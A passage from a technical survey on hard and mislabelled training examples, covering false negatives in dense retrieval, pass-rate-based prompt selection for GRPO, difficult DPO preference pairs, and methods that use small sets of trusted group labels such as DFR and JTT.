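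Both corrections suit data with a few large classes. With ten equal classes, a random image belongs to the query's class one time in ten, so π is about 0.1 for every query. In passage retrieval, π is close to zero for random negatives, so the corrections change almost nothing. For mined negatives, π may be anywhere from zero to well over half, depending on the query. The corrections remove the effect of false negatives only on average and do not identify which passages are false negatives.

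### Filtering with a slower model

A cross-encoder reads the query and a passage together, so it can compare them word by word. It is usually more accurate than a dense retriever but far too slow to run on millions of passages for each query. Qu and colleagues used one to check mined negatives:

1. Train a retriever with in-batch and cross-batch negatives.
2. Train a cross-encoder on the labelled matches and on negatives drawn at random from the retriever's top 1,000 passages.
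3. Retrieve the top passages for each training question, and keep as negatives only those that the cross-encoder scores below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Train a new retriever with these negatives.

Filtering raised MRR from 26.0 to 36.4, so mined negatives now improved MRR by 3 points instead of lowering it by 7. The cross-encoder learned from the same incomplete labels, but its negatives came from the top 1,000 passages, which dilutes the errors. If nine of those passages were unlabelled matches, fewer than 1% of its negatives would be false.

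Filtering does not always work this well. In *WebFAQ 2.0*, Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026) mined negatives for 1.25 million questions in 20 languages and trained on the four that a cross-encoder ranked highest for each question. On MIRACL, a multilingual benchmark, the average nDCG@10 over six languages was 30.8, compared with 40.9 for random negatives. This measure gives relevant results among the top ten more credit the higher they rank, and a perfect score is 100. Discarding the likely false negatives raised the score, but random negatives remained better overall.

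Distillation, which trains the retriever directly on the cross-encoder's scores, worked better outside English. For each query, the retriever learns to reproduce the gap between the cross-encoder's scores for the match and the negative. If the negative is really a match, this gap is close to zero, so training doesn't force the two apart. With the same kind of loss, Yuksel and colleagues improved results on 13 of 14 datasets by refreshing the negatives every 30,000 steps. The average nDCG@10 rose from 46.4 to 47.7, even though the new negatives were more relevant to the queries.

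Distillation depends on graded scores. In *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them*, Takehi, Clavié and colleagues (2025) tried a newer cross-encoder that scored nearly all matches above 0.99 and nearly all negatives below 0.01. Such scores are little more informative than yes-or-no labels. An older cross-encoder gave better results (62.9 compared with 59.9), but the two tests also used different training examples, so the cross-encoders' scores may not explain the whole difference.

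### A cap on the negative's score

A filter that takes less compute uses only the mining model's scores. NV-Retriever (2024) discards every candidate whose score exceeds a fixed percentage of the match's score. *NV-Embed* (2024) adopted this rule with a cap of 95%. If the match scores 0.80, the cap is 0.76, and the hardest passages below it become the negatives.

This rule is common in recent embedding models. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models that search page images, the largest of which led the ViDoRe V3 leaderboard in February 2026. Takehi and colleagues also used 95%, and mined negatives with a much larger embedding model. They mixed in 35% keyword negatives and 30% random ones, because a model trained only on near-matches may learn poor general representations.

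Some developers use a language model to judge the candidates instead. In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Mo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade each candidate as irrelevant, partially relevant or highly relevant, and kept only the irrelevant ones as negatives.

The cap assumes that false negatives score higher than true negatives. In a hypothetical case where their scores overlap, someone asks for the adult dose of a drug, and the labelled match scores 0.80.

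| Candidate passage | Score | Correct label | With a cap of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the adult dose in similar words | 0.79 | Match | Removed |
| Gives the children's dose of the same drug | 0.78 | Non-match | Removed |
| Gives the adult dose in different words | 0.70 | Match | Kept as a negative |
| Gives the adult dose of another drug | 0.60 | Non-match | Kept as a negative |

Here the cap mistakenly keeps a false negative and removes the passage about the children's dose, the true negative from which the retriever could learn most. At τ = 0.05, that passage would have had 37 times the gradient of the one about another drug. The cap removes every non-match that the mining model ranks above the match, so the new retriever never trains on the mining model's clearest ranking errors.

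The effect of a 95% cap also depends on the model's range of scores. If the match scores 0.80, the cap is 0.76. When unrelated passages usually score around 0.70, this cap excludes the top 40% of the range between them and the match. When they score near zero, it excludes only the top 5%.

In *RRRA*, Kim (2025) argues that any global threshold will discard useful negatives for some queries and keep harmful ones for others. Kim instead trains a small additional network to estimate, for each query and passage, whether the negative is false. The paper also tests SimANS, which mostly samples negatives that score close to the match and avoids much harder or easier ones. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, the top passage was right for 50.3% of questions with random negatives, 54.8% with ANCE, 59.7% with SimANS and 63.3% with Kim's method when it changed only the choice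 of negatives. On MS MARCO passages, ANCE scored 14.6%, hardly better than random negatives at 14.3%, while SimANS scored 17.4%. One would expect this if many of the hardest negatives in MS MARCO are false.

### Relabelling with language models

Filters discard false negatives, but these passages answer the query, so they could instead serve as additional matches. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two language models to recover them. The cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the hard negatives for 680,000 training queries. GPT-4o then checked the queries for which GPT-4o-mini had found false negatives, and the passages GPT-4o confirmed became matches. The researchers dropped queries with more than seven confirmed false negatives as too ambiguous.

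GPT-4o found at least one false negative for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO queries (67%), although the paper's text gives the maximum as 56%. The share was 33% for Natural Questions and about 3% for SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers. These are percentages of queries, so they are not comparable with the 70% in the RocketQA check, which is a percentage of passages. Most affected queries had only one false negative, and each MS MARCO query had 25 hard negatives.

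The language models also make mistakes. When a query asked which of two named magazines is about food, GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third food magazine as a match. On 670 pairs that people also judged, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.39 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced these models with Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the query, if there is one, and then ranks these extracts. A passage ranked above the original match becomes a match too. ARHN drops passages ranked below it as ambiguous and keeps only those without an extract as negatives.

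The table compares these treatments for E5-base, a retriever with 110 million parameters. The figures are average nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests. The last column covers the seven datasets not in the training data.

| Treatment of the training data | 16 datasets | 7 unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| Drop every query with a false negative | 50.6 | 42.3 |
| Drop only the false negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 |
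| 95% score cap | 51.1 | 43.1 |
| Relabel false negatives as matches (Thakur and colleagues) | 51.5 | 44.5 |
| ARHN | 52.1 | 44.6 |

Dropping the false negatives helped only slightly, whereas filtering had added 10 points of MRR in RocketQA. A likely reason is that false negatives were a much smaller share of the negatives in this collection. Relabelling them as matches helped more, especially on unseen datasets, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the extra matches. When Thakur and colleagues trained a larger retriever, based on Qwen2.5-7B, its average went from 50.4 to 50.2 with the false negatives dropped and to 51.8 with them relabelled.

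ARHN's lead of 0.6 points is less certain. Choi and colleagues also report scores for ARHN with relabelling alone, but on all 16 datasets these are identical to the scores Thakur and colleagues had published for a different treatment. That treatment dropped the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini found, rather than relabelling them. A copying error seems likely, so the comparison between ARHN's parts is unreliable for this retriever. With a second, larger retriever, relabelling alone raised the average from 54.6 to 55.1, and the full method raised it to 55.4.

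The quality of the labelling model matters more than these differences. When Choi and colleagues used the smaller Qwen3-8B, the average for E5-base fell to 50.1, below the 50.8 without any treatment. Of every ten hard negatives, the smaller model relabelled an average of 3.1 as matches and dropped 3.9, leaving only three for training. The 32-billion-parameter model relabelled 1.6 and dropped 2.2. The smaller model also agreed with human judges less often, so many of its changes were probably wrong.

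## Hard prompts and hard preference pairs in language-model training

A language model may solve a mathematics problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so the hardness of a prompt depends on how often the model fails. The pass rate is the share of the model's sampled answers that succeed. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 is hard, and one with a pass rate of 0.9 is easy. Like a ranking by current loss, a ranking by pass rate depends on the model and changes during training.

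Pass rates matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. For mathematics, a program typically compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. When there is no reference answer, developers often train on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. Hard prompts have helped in reinforcement learning, but hard pairs seem to harm preference training.

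### How GRPO learns from differences in reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for training on such rewards. The "group" in its name is a set of answers to one prompt, not a subset of the data. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Sample n answers from the current model and compute the reward r of each.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the n rewards.
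3. Give each answer an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

If a fraction q of the answers is right, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A right answer therefore has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), and a wrong one has −√(q/(1 − q)). With four right answers out of eight, the advantages are 1 and −1. With one right answer out of eight, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38.

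If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then teaches the model nothing in that step. For a pass rate p, the probability of a mixed set, with at least one right and one wrong answer, is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | Mixed sets, 4 answers | Mixed sets, 8 answers | Answers sampled per mixed set of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | 8 |
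| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 14 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% | 104 |

Dividing by σ makes the mean squared advantage 1 in every mixed set, so these percentages also measure the average strength of the signal. A rare success on a hard prompt gets a large advantage, but not large enough to make up for all the sets with no success. Prompts that the model solves about half the time are the most useful per sampled answer.

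### Group DRO over difficulty bins

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, applied group DRO to prompts of different difficulty. Their groups are ten bins based on pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight answers is right. The method, Prompt-GDRO, adds four steps to GRPO:

1. Track each prompt's recent pass@8 and assign the prompt to a bin (below 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on). A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by some margin.
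2. Average the training loss over the prompts in each bin, and smooth this average over time.
3. Give each bin a weight that grows exponentially with its smoothed loss, up to a cap of 15.
4. Multiply the advantages of each prompt's answers by the weight of its bin.

A second method, Rollout-GDRO, does not change the weights but varies the number of answers per prompt between 2 and 12, with an average of 4. At a pass rate of 0.1, going from 4 to 12 answers raises the probability of getting both correct and incorrect answers from 34% to 72%. According to the paper's theory, the number of answers should be proportional to the square root of a bin's gradient variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many.

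Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives pass@8 on test benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The paper reports that Prompt-GDRO improved on GRPO's scores by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% in relative terms, or 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The average accuracy of single answers also rose. On the MATH 500 benchmark, it went from 50.6% to 63.2% for the smallest model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the largest.

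Prompt-GDRO shifted weight mainly to bins with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%. These prompts are fairly hard, since a pass@8 of 60% corresponds to a pass rate of only 0.11, and 90% to 0.25. All prompts with a higher pass rate share the top bin. The weight did not go to the hardest prompts, which are in the bottom bin and have a pass rate below about 0.013.

The loss here is computed from the advantages, which sum to zero in every answer set. Apart from the penalty, a prompt's average loss is therefore zero when the model being updated is the one that produced the answers, and it changes only as the two drift apart. A prompt that always fails has advantages of zero, so its loss can be lower than that of a prompt with mixed results. Group DRO would favour the bottom bin if the loss were the failure rate, but with this loss its usual guarantee does not limit the failure rate of the worst bin.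 Weighting the bottom bin 15 times as heavily would also achieve little, because the extra weight has no effect on advantages of zero.

Panaganti and colleagues' main results measure average performance across benchmarks, not performance on the hardest prompts. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, they measured single-answer accuracy on the worst group, which was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

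Panaganti and colleagues' results table uses each run's best checkpoint, which can favour a method with erratic scores, and it gives no measure of variation between runs. They call the study exploratory. They did not combine the two methods or systematically vary the number of bins, and they warn that noisy rewards could put prompts in the wrong bin.

### Choosing prompts under an annotation budget

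Writing or checking reference answers costs money, so a developer may have to choose prompts before training starts. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared four ways to choose 10% of a pool of prompts. Before GRPO training, they sampled five or ten answers to each prompt from the model, then selected the prompts with the highest pass rates, the lowest pass rates, or pass rates near the median, or a random set. They trained on each set for the same number of steps.

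The table shows test accuracy gains in percentage points. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and Shuffled Objects tests whether a model can keep track of objects as people swap them.

| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
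| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled Objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

The hardest prompts gave the largest gain in every row. They often beat the easiest prompts by more than 20 points, but a developer would otherwise choose prompts at random, and the hardest prompts beat a random selection by only 1 to 5 points on GSM8K. The lead over random selection was larger on Shuffled Objects, where 10% of the training pool is just 12 prompts.

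Pikus and colleagues attribute the result to mixed answer sets. For the Qwen and Phi models on GSM8K, 30% to 40% of training steps had mixed sets with the hardest prompts and 4% to 8% with the easiest. Across all models and selection rules, the share of mixed sets accounted for 66% of the variance in the gains. Mixed sets cannot be the whole explanation, because medium prompts gave these three models slightly more of them than random prompts did, but 3 to 11 points less improvement. Random prompts cover a wider range of problems, which may have helped.

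A second experiment used only training prompts with a pass rate below 25%, which made up 343 to 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems, depending on the model. The three models reached 84% to 92% accuracy, compared with 77% to 85% after training on all 1,000 problems for the same number of steps. The evidence for gains on harder problems is much weaker. Of 15 competition questions, the model trained on the hardest prompts solved six within eight attempts, and the untrained model solved five.

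Other work favours moderately difficult prompts. Pikus and colleagues describe a method by Sun and colleagues (2025) that keeps choosing such prompts during training and reuses recent answers. The method reached a target performance 25% to 65% faster than standard GRPO.

The two findings are compatible, because Sun and colleagues update their choice of prompts as the model improves, while Pikus and colleagues choose once. Suppose one prompt starts with a pass rate of 0.1 and another with 0.9, and each stage of training multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. The hard prompt's pass rate goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that eight answers to it include both right and wrong ones goes from 57% to 99% and back to 57%. For the easy prompt, that probability also starts at 57% but falls to 9% and then 1%. Prompts that are chosen once have to remain useful throughout training,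 so they should start out hard.

However, the model must be able to solve the hard prompts some of the time. These models can solve GSM8K problems, and even on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.2, a model will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. In a pool of research-level problems, the model might never solve any of the hardest tenth, and those problems would then provide no training signal for GRPO.

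The experiment also differs from a real annotation problem, where the developer has not yet paid for the reference answers needed to calculate a pass rate. The developer would need a substitute for the pass rate, such as how often the sampled answers disagree with one another.

### Wrong reference answers

If the right answer to a problem is 42 but the reference answer is 24, a model that always answers 42 has a pass rate of zero, so the prompt looks as hard as one the model cannot solve.

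A prompt with a wrong reference answer can do less harm under GRPO than a wrong label does under cross-entropy. If the reference answer is wrongly given as 24 and the model never samples 24, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The prompt does harm if the model sometimes makes the same mistake. If the model answers 24 once in 100 attempts, about 8% of its sets of eight answers include a 24. In a typical set of this kind, the single 24 gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven right answers gets −0.38. Training then makes the mistake more common, so more sets include it.

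Choosing prompts by low pass rate would concentrate errors in the reference answers. If 2% of the reference answers for the 7,473 GSM8K training problems were wrong, nearly all of the roughly 150 affected prompts could end up in the hardest tenth. About a fifth of the selected prompts would then have wrong reference answers, compared with 2% of a random selection. The good results with the hardest GSM8K prompts suggest either that errors were rarer than this or that most of them produced no gradient.

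The sampled answers can help identify errors in the reference answers. If nearly all of them agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong. When a problem is too hard for the model, its wrong answers are more likely to vary. This check fails when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

### Difficult preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. It compares the current model's probability π for each answer with the probability π₀ before this training:

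m = β [ log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ]

The margin m is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β is a scaling constant. The sigmoid function turns m into a probability p that the preferred answer is better, and the loss is −log p. The size of the gradient with respect to m is 1 − p, so a pair at p = 0.1 has nine times the gradient of one at p = 0.9. DPO therefore already concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Unlike GRPO, it still produces a gradient on examples that the model always gets wrong.

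*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* measures a preference pair's difficulty by its validation loss, which is its average loss under models trained on halves of the data that exclude it. This is close to the irreducible loss in RHO-LOSS. This difficulty was fairly stable, since models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, even when the training data varied.

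With four models and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of preference pairs worked better than training on all of them. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little further difference. The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on only the easiest pairs.

The table compares it with standard DPO and with a version in which a separate reward model corrects labels it classifies as wrong. The figures are win rates, the share of cases in which a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to an older GPT-4 model's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer long answers.

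| Model and test | DPO | DPO, corrected labels | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 13.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.5% | 15.9% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.2% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 16.2% | 24.1% |

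Some of the AlpacaEval gain comes from longer answers, since the gain shrinks when length is controlled for. The researchers also chose to keep 50% of the pairs after earlier experiments on the same AlpacaEval prompts, although with a different judge. That choice may have inflated the AlpacaEval results, but it is less likely to explain the gains of 7 to 8 points on Arena-Hard.

### Reversing the focal loss

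Discarding half the pairs is a drastic step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, instead reduce the weight of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. They cite earlier evidence that DPO rarely corrects such pairs, despite the large gradients it gives them. FocalPO replaces the focal loss's factor, (1 − p)^γ, with p^γ:

L = −p^γ log p

Differentiating with respect to the margin m gives a gradient of size

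(1 − p) × p^γ × (1 + γ log p)

The first factor is DPO's gradient, and FocalPO multiplies it by the other two. At γ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, a pair at p = 0.9 keeps 99% of its DPO gradient, one at p = 0.1 keeps 79%, and one at p = 0.001 keeps 46%. The correction is mild, since the gradient is still largest for misranked pairs. It peaks at p ≈ 0.1 and shrinks at lower p, where the model is more confident in the wrong ranking.

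With Llama-3-8B, FocalPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 49.8% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 33.1% to 34.6%. With Mistral-7B, it raised the AlpacaEval rate from 18.6% to 20.1% and the Arena-Hard rate from 16.4% to 17.1%. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose by 6.5 points for Llama and 1.9 points for Mistral. FocalPO's results ranged from 1.3 points worse to 2.3 points better than those of SimPO, another variant of DPO.

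Liu and colleagues also tested the original focal factor, which upweights misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. But this test used γ = 1, which cuts the gradient at p = 0.9 by about 80%, whereas FocalPO cuts the gradient at p = 0.1 by only 21%. The poor result may therefore come from losing most of the signal from correctly ranked pairs rather than from upweighting misranked ones.

### Capacity, wrong labels or near-ties

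*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* concludes that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Its main evidence is a comparison of Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes, trained on pairs in order of difficulty. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model, as expected if larger models can learn subtler differences between answers.

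Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. A larger model may be better at telling mislabelled pairs from valid but difficult ones, which would concentrate the mislabelled pairs at the end of its ranking. It could then use more of the data before reaching them. The percentages are also imprecise, because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model size on a single small dataset.

Other evidence on wrong labels is mixed. Difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner dataset. Yet correcting labels with a reward model improved DPO's win rates by less than one point. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the harm, unless the reward model missed most of them.

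A third possibility is that many difficult pairs are near-ties. If two answers are about equally good, the recorded preference is nearly random, so no model of any size can predict it reliably, and flipping the label does not help. FocalPO's results do not distinguish between these explanations, since giving misranked pairs less weight could help in all three cases. New human judgements of the difficult pairs would be more informative. If several people agreed with the recorded label, the likely problem would be the model's capacity. If they agreed on the opposite label, the recorded one would probably be wrong, and if they were divided, the pair would be a near-tie.

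### Domains in pretraining

Developers have to decide how much pretraining data to use from each domain, such as web pages, books and code. Raw loss is a poor guide because some domains are more predictable than others.

DoReMi (2023) trains a small model by applying group DRO to the gap between its loss and a reference model's loss, then uses the average domain weights from that run to set the data mixture for a much larger model. Sheared LLaMA changes the mixture during training, sampling more from domains whose loss is furthest above a target. Both subtract a reference value from the model's loss, as reducible holdout loss does, but for whole domains instead of single examples or tokens.

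Cao and colleagues cite such dynamic reweighting as a successful large-scale use of group DRO. In 2026, they tested language-model pretraining with an update rule from their theory of a single neuron, and they describe the results only as promising. The rule extrapolates from the latest change in the domain weights, which takes little memory because there are far fewer domains than model parameters. The automatic rule in *Beyond Data Schedule* instead gave less weight to the domain with the higher loss, so recent methods differ on whether a higher loss raises or lowers a domain's weight.

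## What a small set of trusted labels adds

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. Much of the gain of several methods comes from trusted labels like these, a small set of labels or group annotations that someone has checked.

Liu and colleagues measured this by tuning three methods twice on the validation data, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The figures are worst-group test accuracies.

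| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, JTT lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, which left it with no advantage over ERM. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports worst-group accuracies of 74.9% and 46.9% on the same datasets for ERM networks trained without any group labels.

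Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker ℓ2 penalties and longer training. Both help a network memorise rare examples, which makes upweighting less effective.

### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with group labels should train on them and not just use them for tuning. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only a network's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer adds up these features with learned weights to score each class. DFR works as follows:

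1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Take all the validation examples from the smallest group and equally many from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections and average the resulting weights.

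The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. The table compares DFR with ERM and with group DRO, which uses group labels for the whole training set.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
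| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR matched group DRO on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds, however, DFR had access to more images from the two rare groups than group DRO did. These groups make up about 600 of the 1,199 validation images but only 240 of the 4,795 training images.

Refitting can work only if the network has already learned features of the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the spurious correlation had barely hindered the other networks in learning to recognise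 the birds.

A simplified network with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the bird feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. If the last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network classifies it as a landbird. On grey it scores 1 and is classified correctly. Lowering the background feature's weight to 0.1 raises the score on land to 0.9 without changing either feature.

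These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which may have supplied some of the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer could identify the harder object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. When the digit always matched the label, refitting still worked on some tasks but not on the hardest one, telling cars from trucks.

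### Where refitting falls short

The new layer must be trained on balanced data. Zhang and Ré trained their linear classifier for CLIP features on the imbalanced training set. The classifier did badly on Waterbirds and caused even more harm on CelebA, where it raised average accuracy from 81.9% with CLIP's own predictions to 94.7% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9%.

Refitting the last layer on examples that the network has not trained on also helps. When Nguyen and colleagues refit it on the original training images, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA. When they instead held out 30% of the training data for the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.6% and 90.6%. This fits their observation that a network's features separate the rare groups better on unseen images.

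Some failures come from the features themselves. Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the last layer and for the layers below it. Balancing the last layer's data clearly helped with spurious correlations and rare classes. It did not help when an attribute was merely rare, though balancing the lower layers' data then gave a small gain. Neither helped with attributes missing from the training data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

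### Predicting the missing group labels

Another way to use a few group labels is to predict the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) trains a separate network to recognise the attribute, such as the background, from the annotated validation examples and the unannotated training examples. The predicted attribute and the known class label together determine each training example's group. A final network then trains on these groups with group DRO.

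With all the validation group labels, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA, 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Group DRO with annotations for every training example was at most 2.4 points better on any of them. On CelebA, this method reached comparable accuracy with 19,867 annotated images instead of more than 160,000. It probably inherits group DRO's weakness to label noise.

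### How few labels are enough

The next table shows worst-group accuracy as the number of annotated validation examples shrinks. The last row shows the method of Nguyen and colleagues, which refits the last layer with group DRO.

| Dataset and method | All | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| Waterbirds, predicted groups | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
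| Waterbirds, refitted last layer | 90.9% | 90.4% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| CelebA, predicted groups | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, refitted last layer | 88.5% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

In Liu and colleagues' table, JTT's accuracy fell sharply only on Waterbirds with 5% of the validation set. The caption places this drop on CelebA, but the paper's text matches the table, reporting high accuracy with 119 Waterbirds images (10%) and 993 CelebA images (5%).

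Only about 60 images remain in 5% of the Waterbirds validation set, and about seven of them show waterbirds on land. One error changes the measured accuracy on that group by about 15 points, which makes the best settings hard to identify. But 5% of the CelebA validation set probably contains only about eight blond men, and JTT's performance did not drop there, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

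With only 5% of the annotated examples on Waterbirds, the method that predicts groups lost only about two points, and the one that refits the last layer lost about three. Both methods train on the annotated examples, whereas JTT uses them only to choose between trained networks. Nguyen and colleagues normally use half of the annotated examples to refit the layer and half to choose settings, which would leave about 30 images for each.

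*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports a similar figure for its method, POTER, which upweights training images that resemble a trusted reference set. Cutting the reference set from 599 Waterbirds images to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%, but the full annotated validation set was still available for choosing settings.

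### Learning the weights from clean examples

Trusted labels can also set the weight of each training example directly. In 2018, Ren and colleagues proposed learning these weights from a small validation set with correct labels, an approach known as meta-reweighting. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse a version with three steps:

1. Take a trial gradient step on the weighted training examples.
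2. Measure the loss on the clean set after this step, and change each example's weight in the direction that lowers this loss. Keep the weights between 0 and 1.
3. Return to the parameters from before the trial step and take the real step with the new weights.

A training example gains weight if a gradient step on it would lower the clean set's loss. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss and v the gradient of the clean set's loss. With weight w and learning rate η, the step changes the parameters by −ηwg and the clean loss by about −ηw(g·v). A larger weight therefore lowers the clean loss if g·v is positive. If v = (1, 0), an example with g = (2, 1) gains weight because g·v = 2, while one with g = (−1, 1) loses weight because g·v = −1.

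For very wide networks with two classes and the squared loss, Zhang and colleagues prove that training passes through three phases. In the first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0. In the second, the weights of mislabelled examples stay at 0 while the network learns the clean set. In the third, the clean loss and v are both close to zero, so small approximation errors can outweigh the signal and mislabelled examples may regain some weight. In a test on handwritten digits, their weights rose only slightly and slowly, but this could still let the network overfit to wrong labels. A developer could avoid this by freezing the example weights once the clean loss stops falling.

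The proof assumes that the network treats examples of the same class as similar and examples of different classes as dissimilar. Waterbirds on land can violate this assumption because they share a background with most landbirds. If the clean set consists mainly of common cases, training on a waterbird on land may make the network worse at classifying the clean landbirds, and the example may then be downweighted just as a mislabelled landbird would be. A clean set therefore needs enough rare cases as well as correct labels.

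### Ranking the methods without group labels

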